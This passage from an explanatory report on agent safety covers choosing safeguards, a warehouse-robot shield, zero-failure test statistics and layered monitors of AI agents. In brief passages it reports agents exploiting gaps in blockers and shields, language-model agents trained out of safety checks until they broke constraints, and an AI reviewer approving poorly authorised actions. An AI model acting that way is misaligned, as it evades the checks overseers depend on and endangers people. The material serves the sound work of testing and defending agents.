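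The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would have to think of the limits themselves, and most of the people in Yan's study put off that decision by choosing "ask". A stated limit is also not always binding. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. If a limit is meant to be absolute, a program has to enforce it as a fixed rule before any model weighs the risk.

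## Choosing, combining and testing the methods

A machine can cause several kinds of harm, and a method that prevents one may not prevent another. Choosing methods therefore starts with listing the possible harms and answering the same questions about each.

### Six questions about each danger

1. Can someone state the danger in advance? If so, a program can enforce the statement from the first step, as a fixed rule or a shield. If people only recognise the danger when they see it, they have to block actions, take over or compare behaviour.
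2. Is there a usable model of the environment? A shield needs one that covers everything relevant to safety. Without it, an engineer can write a fixed rule with a generous margin, or pair a monitor with a fallback controller.
3. Can a person react in time? People's timing is inconsistent, so takeovers and manual blocking suit tasks that are slow or can pause.
4. Is the harm reversible? If someone can undo it by restoring a backup or picking up a box, the agent can make the mistake and learn from people's comparisons afterwards. Irreversible harm needs a safeguard that acts before the agent does.
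5. Is the harm locally avoidable? If so, checking the next action is enough. Otherwise the safeguard has to look further ahead or forbid an earlier step.
6. How rarely does the agent attempt it? If a blocker needs 120 examples, as in Pong, and the agent attempts one catastrophe a day, collecting them takes four months. Rules and shields need no examples.

A shield may be enough if the answers to the first two questions are yes. It doesn't depend on a person reacting in time, and it can prevent harm that is irreversible, rare or not locally avoidable. If nobody can state the danger or react in time, and the harm is irreversible, none of these methods is adequate, and the agent should not do the task outside a simulator.

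| Method | What the person supplies | When it acts | What it guarantees, and on what condition | Human cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Choices between clips | After the action, through the reward | Nothing about any single action | Half an hour to five hours per task in the first study | The agent exploits errors in the reward model |
| Takeover | Skilled control at full speed | Just before or during an error | Nothing, because it depends on the person noticing | Constant attention | The person reacts too late or not at all |
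| Blocker | Decisions to allow or block | Before each action | No guarantee; a measured miss rate holds only for similar situations | 4.4 hours for one simple danger in Pong | The agent finds a danger that looks unfamiliar |
| Fixed rule | A condition and a response | Before each action | The forbidden action never runs, if the rule covers it and the inputs are right | Writing the rule, and revising it after changes | A gap in the rule or a wrong sensor reading |
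| Monitor and fallback controller | Alarm limits and a trusted controller | When the alarm goes off | Recovery, if the controller can still succeed from that state | Engineering and checking | The alarm comes too late |
| Shield | A safety condition and a model | Before each action, possibly long before the harm | No violation, or a limited risk, if the model and the observed state are right | An expert's time to write and check the model | The environment departs from the model |
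| Approval prompt | A yes or no | Before the action | Nothing, because it depends on attention | One interruption per action | The person approves without reading |

### A warehouse robot with four safeguards

Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm learns to take goods from shelves to a packing table. On the way it crosses an aisle where people walk. It could hit someone, drop the goods or handle the goods roughly.

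The speed limit becomes a fixed rule because it is easy to state and needs no model. The robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second, or 0.3 if its person detection is off. The lower figure comes from ISO 3691-4, an international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a truck with more than half a metre of clearance all round may drive at its rated speed while person detection is active, but only at 0.3 metres per second without it. Speed limits make trips longer, and Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* notes that vehicles currently slow down in areas meant for people even when nobody is there.

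A rule that depends on distance wastes less time. In a simulated box-picking task, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) used a rule that stopped a robot arm when a person was within 1.2 metres, allowed full speed beyond 2.4 metres and set three speed steps in between. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a real factory robot that stops if anything enters its workspace and slows to 70 per cent if something is just outside it. A neural network detects the obstacles, so the rule is only as reliable as the network. The paper calls the system a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

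The walking aisle needs a shield because people move while the robot brakes. The safety condition is that the robot must be standing still before anyone can touch it. If v is its speed, τ the time between decisions, a its braking power and w the fastest speed at which people walk, the robot must start braking when the nearest person is this far away:

distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + w(τ + v/a)

The first two terms are the robot's own stopping distance, and the last is how far a person can walk while it stops. With τ = 0.1 seconds, a = 1 metre per second squared and w = 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 0.7 metres at 0.3 metres per second and 3.8 metres at full speed. The robot's stopping distance accounts for only 1.3 metres of this full-speed figure. If a shelf could hide someone a metre away, the shield has to treat that spot as occupied and limit the robot to about 0.4 metres per second.

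According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4 requires a truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The shield covers a case that this standard leaves out, but it still depends on its model. If someone ran at 4 metres per second, the robot would need 7.7 metres.

A moving arm is harder to make safe than a moving base, because any part of it can hit something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a safety filter to an already trained robot policy, which reduced the rate of collisions with moving hazards in simulation from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. That rate is still far too high if the hazard is a person, so the warehouse robot keeps its arm folded whenever it is in the aisle.

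Nobody can list in advance every object that is awkward to grasp, such as a torn bag or a box wedged behind another. An operator therefore takes over when a grasp goes wrong, and the agent learns from the corrections. This works because the robot stands still while it grasps, so a person has time to react, and a dropped box is usually a tolerable loss. Fragile or hazardous goods don't meet these conditions, so a fixed rule makes the robot skip them.

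People judge the robot's handling style by comparing clips of it at work, because style is a matter of taste and a jerky movement does no lasting harm. If this takes 700 comparisons, as the simulated robot tasks did in 2017, one person needs about 45 minutes.

### Which layer has the last word

Every movement passes through the speed rule and then the shield, whether the agent or the operator proposes it. The shield comes last because it has to check the movement the robot will actually make. If the speed rule came afterwards, it could slow a movement that was safe only because it was fast. The reward model affects what the agent proposes, but it cannot override either safeguard. An emergency stop works independently of all the software.

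The two safeguards can still conflict. Suppose the robot is halfway across the aisle when a forklift approaches, and the shield only allows it to leave at 1 metre per second. If the person detection then fails, the speed limit drops to 0.3 metres per second and no movement satisfies both safeguards. Engineers can prevent this by including the speed limit and a possible detector failure in the shield's model. The robot then enters the aisle only if it could still get clear at 0.3 metres per second.

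In a busy aisle, that may be impossible. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that no program can compute a shield if no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement. A warehouse can also change the environment, for example by installing a gate. The robot also needs a fallback for situations the model doesn't cover. It brakes, stays put and sounds a horn, which is reasonable because people can walk around it and a forklift driver can stop.

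An operator may also disagree with the shield, for instance when freeing a box would mean swinging the arm into the aisle. The operator cannot switch the shield off from the controls. A supervisor must first close the aisle, and the shield is then updated to show that nobody can enter. This fits the supervisor's role in the EU's new machinery rules. According to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

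### How much a test without a miss proves

To test the shield, the warehouse staff push a dummy into the robot's path 120 times, at different places and speeds and in different light. The robot stops every time. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)¹²⁰. The largest m that would still give it a chance of at least 5 per cent is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5 per cent

So at 95 per cent confidence, the shield may still miss up to one danger in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The two-sided interval used earlier for robust shields would give 3.0 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who report operations without complications. For more than 30 trials, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

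The miss rate applies only when there is a danger to miss. If the agent attempts a catastrophe once in 100 episodes, the share of episodes that may end in one is

1/100 × 1/40 = 1/4,000

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Catastrophes, at one attempt per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 1 in 1,050 episodes |
| 120 | 2.5% | Up to 1 in 4,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
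| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 in 100,000 |

A robot that makes 200 trips a day completes 4,000 in 20 working days. The figures are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show this. Retzlaff and colleagues leave it to experts in the task, who can judge whether such a risk is acceptable, to decide whether an agent is ready.

The calculation treats the attempt rate as known. If that rate is also an upper limit from a test in which no events occurred, multiplying the two limits gives a more pessimistic result than 95 per cent confidence requires, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

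The trials must be independent. If the staff had pushed the dummy out only 12 times and counted ten video frames from each, they would still have only 12 trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be 22 per cent. The trials must also be new to the safeguard. The Pong blocker of Saunders and colleagues learned from 120 catastrophes, but because those were training examples, they are not evidence that its miss rate is below 2.5 per cent.

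If the shield misses one of the 120 dummies, the limit rises to 3.9 per cent. Fixing the fault and repeating only the failed trial does not bring the limit back to 2.5 per cent, because the repaired shield is a new safeguard and needs a new test.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests are slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained an agent to keep a simulated human body standing. The agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random test of that many episodes would have had a 37 per cent chance of recording no falls.

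The researchers found falls much faster by using earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They trained a neural network on data from these versions to predict which starting positions were dangerous, then tested those positions first. The median number of episodes needed to find a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. In a driving simulator, the first crash came after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

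A targeted test exaggerates the failure rate, but weighting can correct this. If testers choose a starting position 100 times as often as it occurs in normal use, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. The search works less well if the finished agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not.

Harm that takes several steps needs a different calculation. Suppose an agent must succeed at four steps in order, has a 1 per cent chance of success at each attempt and makes 100 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of completing all four is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, as a robot does when it pushes a pallet a little further into a fire exit each day, the chance is 1.8 per cent.

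*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testing each step of a task separately can prove about the whole task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. At 97.5 per cent confidence, its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 per cent over 169 attempts if a failure erases all progress, but over only 10 attempts if a failure erases none. Both results assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

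### Why a learning agent makes the estimate too hopeful

The figure of one in 4,000 holds only if the dangerous actions in use resemble those in the test and the agent keeps attempting them at the same rate. If the agent is rewarded for dangerous actions that the safeguard misses, both the kind of action it attempts and the rate will change.

The Road Runner agent did so when it got past its blocker. In the warehouse, suppose crossing the aisle without slowing down saves time, and the shield misses one of the 40 ways to do it because a pillar blocks the sensor's view. The agent gives up the 39 that the shield stops and repeats the one that works. The shield now misses every attempt instead of one in 40, and the agent can make an attempt on every trip instead of one in 100.

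The attempt rate can rise even if the safeguard has no gap. *TAP* (2026) studied language-model agents on tasks where acting at once was quicker than checking first but caused harm in about one episode in ten. The agents sometimes checked at first, but training on average reward eliminated the checks because the harmful episodes were too rare to outweigh the time saved. On one benchmark, all three models ended up breaking the safety constraint in almost every risky episode.

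*CORE-RL* (2026) uses exact confidence limits to measure the reliability of trained policies, and notes that these limits require independent episodes with the same distribution of outcomes. An agent that is still learning does not meet this condition, so the warehouse should freeze the policy before the test and repeat the test after every update. It can also train a second agent in a simulator and reward it for getting past the shield. If that agent finds the gap behind the pillar, the staff can move the sensor before the working robot finds the gap too.

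### When two miss rates multiply

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough, so a system needs several protections and must stay safe when some of them fail. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If m₁ is the miss rate of the first layer, both miss with probability

m₁ × (the second layer's miss rate among the dangers that the first one missed)

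Multiplying the two layers' ordinary miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the second layer catches the first layer's misses as often as it catches other mistakes.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of each action for known patterns. The others were language models acting as judges:

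| Pair | Miss rates | If multiplied | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. Judges from different companies also missed many of the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar finding for programs written by language models. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that would have been possible if their errors had been independent.

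A layer's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. The layers could also refer an action to a person. If those referrals count as misses, three judges from one company let 32 of the 560 actions through. A fourth judge, from another company, would have stopped 13 of those 32, and the rules would have stopped 28. Yet on their own, the rules missed 13.9 per cent of all the actions, compared with 9.8 per cent for the fourth judge. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the rules and judges together caught no additional actions.

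These results do not prove that rules and judges make independent errors, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past them. The rules also missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in a field they had not been written for, and independent errors are little help when one layer misses that many.

The miss rate also depends on how testers count referrals. The fourth judge referred many actions to a person, and its miss rate falls from 9.8 to 1.4 per cent if each referral counts as a catch. The lower figure is right only if the person then stops the action, which people seldom did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

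In the warehouse, the speed rule and the shield both rely on the same person detector. If each fails in 1 per cent of dangerous situations, and half of those failures come from the detector, both fail together in about 0.5 per cent of situations, or one in 200. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in 10,000, but that assumes the failures are independent. A separate sensor, such as a bumper that cuts the motor on contact, would add more protection than another rule based on the same detector.

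### Signs of failure in use

The robot's log should show what the agent proposed, which layer changed it and what the robot did. Several changes in these records call for a closer look:

- **More blocks.** The agent may be testing the limits of the safeguard, people may be using the aisle differently, or a dirty sensor may be causing false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39 to 58 per cent of the alarms from widely used agent monitors concerned safe behaviour, so someone has to examine a sample before deciding which explanation is right.
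- **Fewer blocks and a sudden rise in reward.** The agent may have learned the task, or it may have found a gap. Recordings of its most successful trips are the best place to look.
- **Fewer rejections by people.** The agent may have improved, or people may have stopped reading the requests. Planting a dangerous request that cannot actually run shows which.
- **New kinds of states.** New shelves, a different floor or an unfamiliar route can make the old miss rate irrelevant. The check should use raw sensor data as well as the agent's own confidence, which was a poor guide in the CoinRun experiments.
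- **More time under the operator or the fallback controller.** A good safety record may then say little about the agent.

The staff should decide in advance how large a change in the number of blocked movements stops the robot. If the shield normally blocks 20 movements a day and the blocks are independent, chance alone would produce 35 or more on fewer than one day in 500. If that happens, the robot should stay parked until someone has found the cause.
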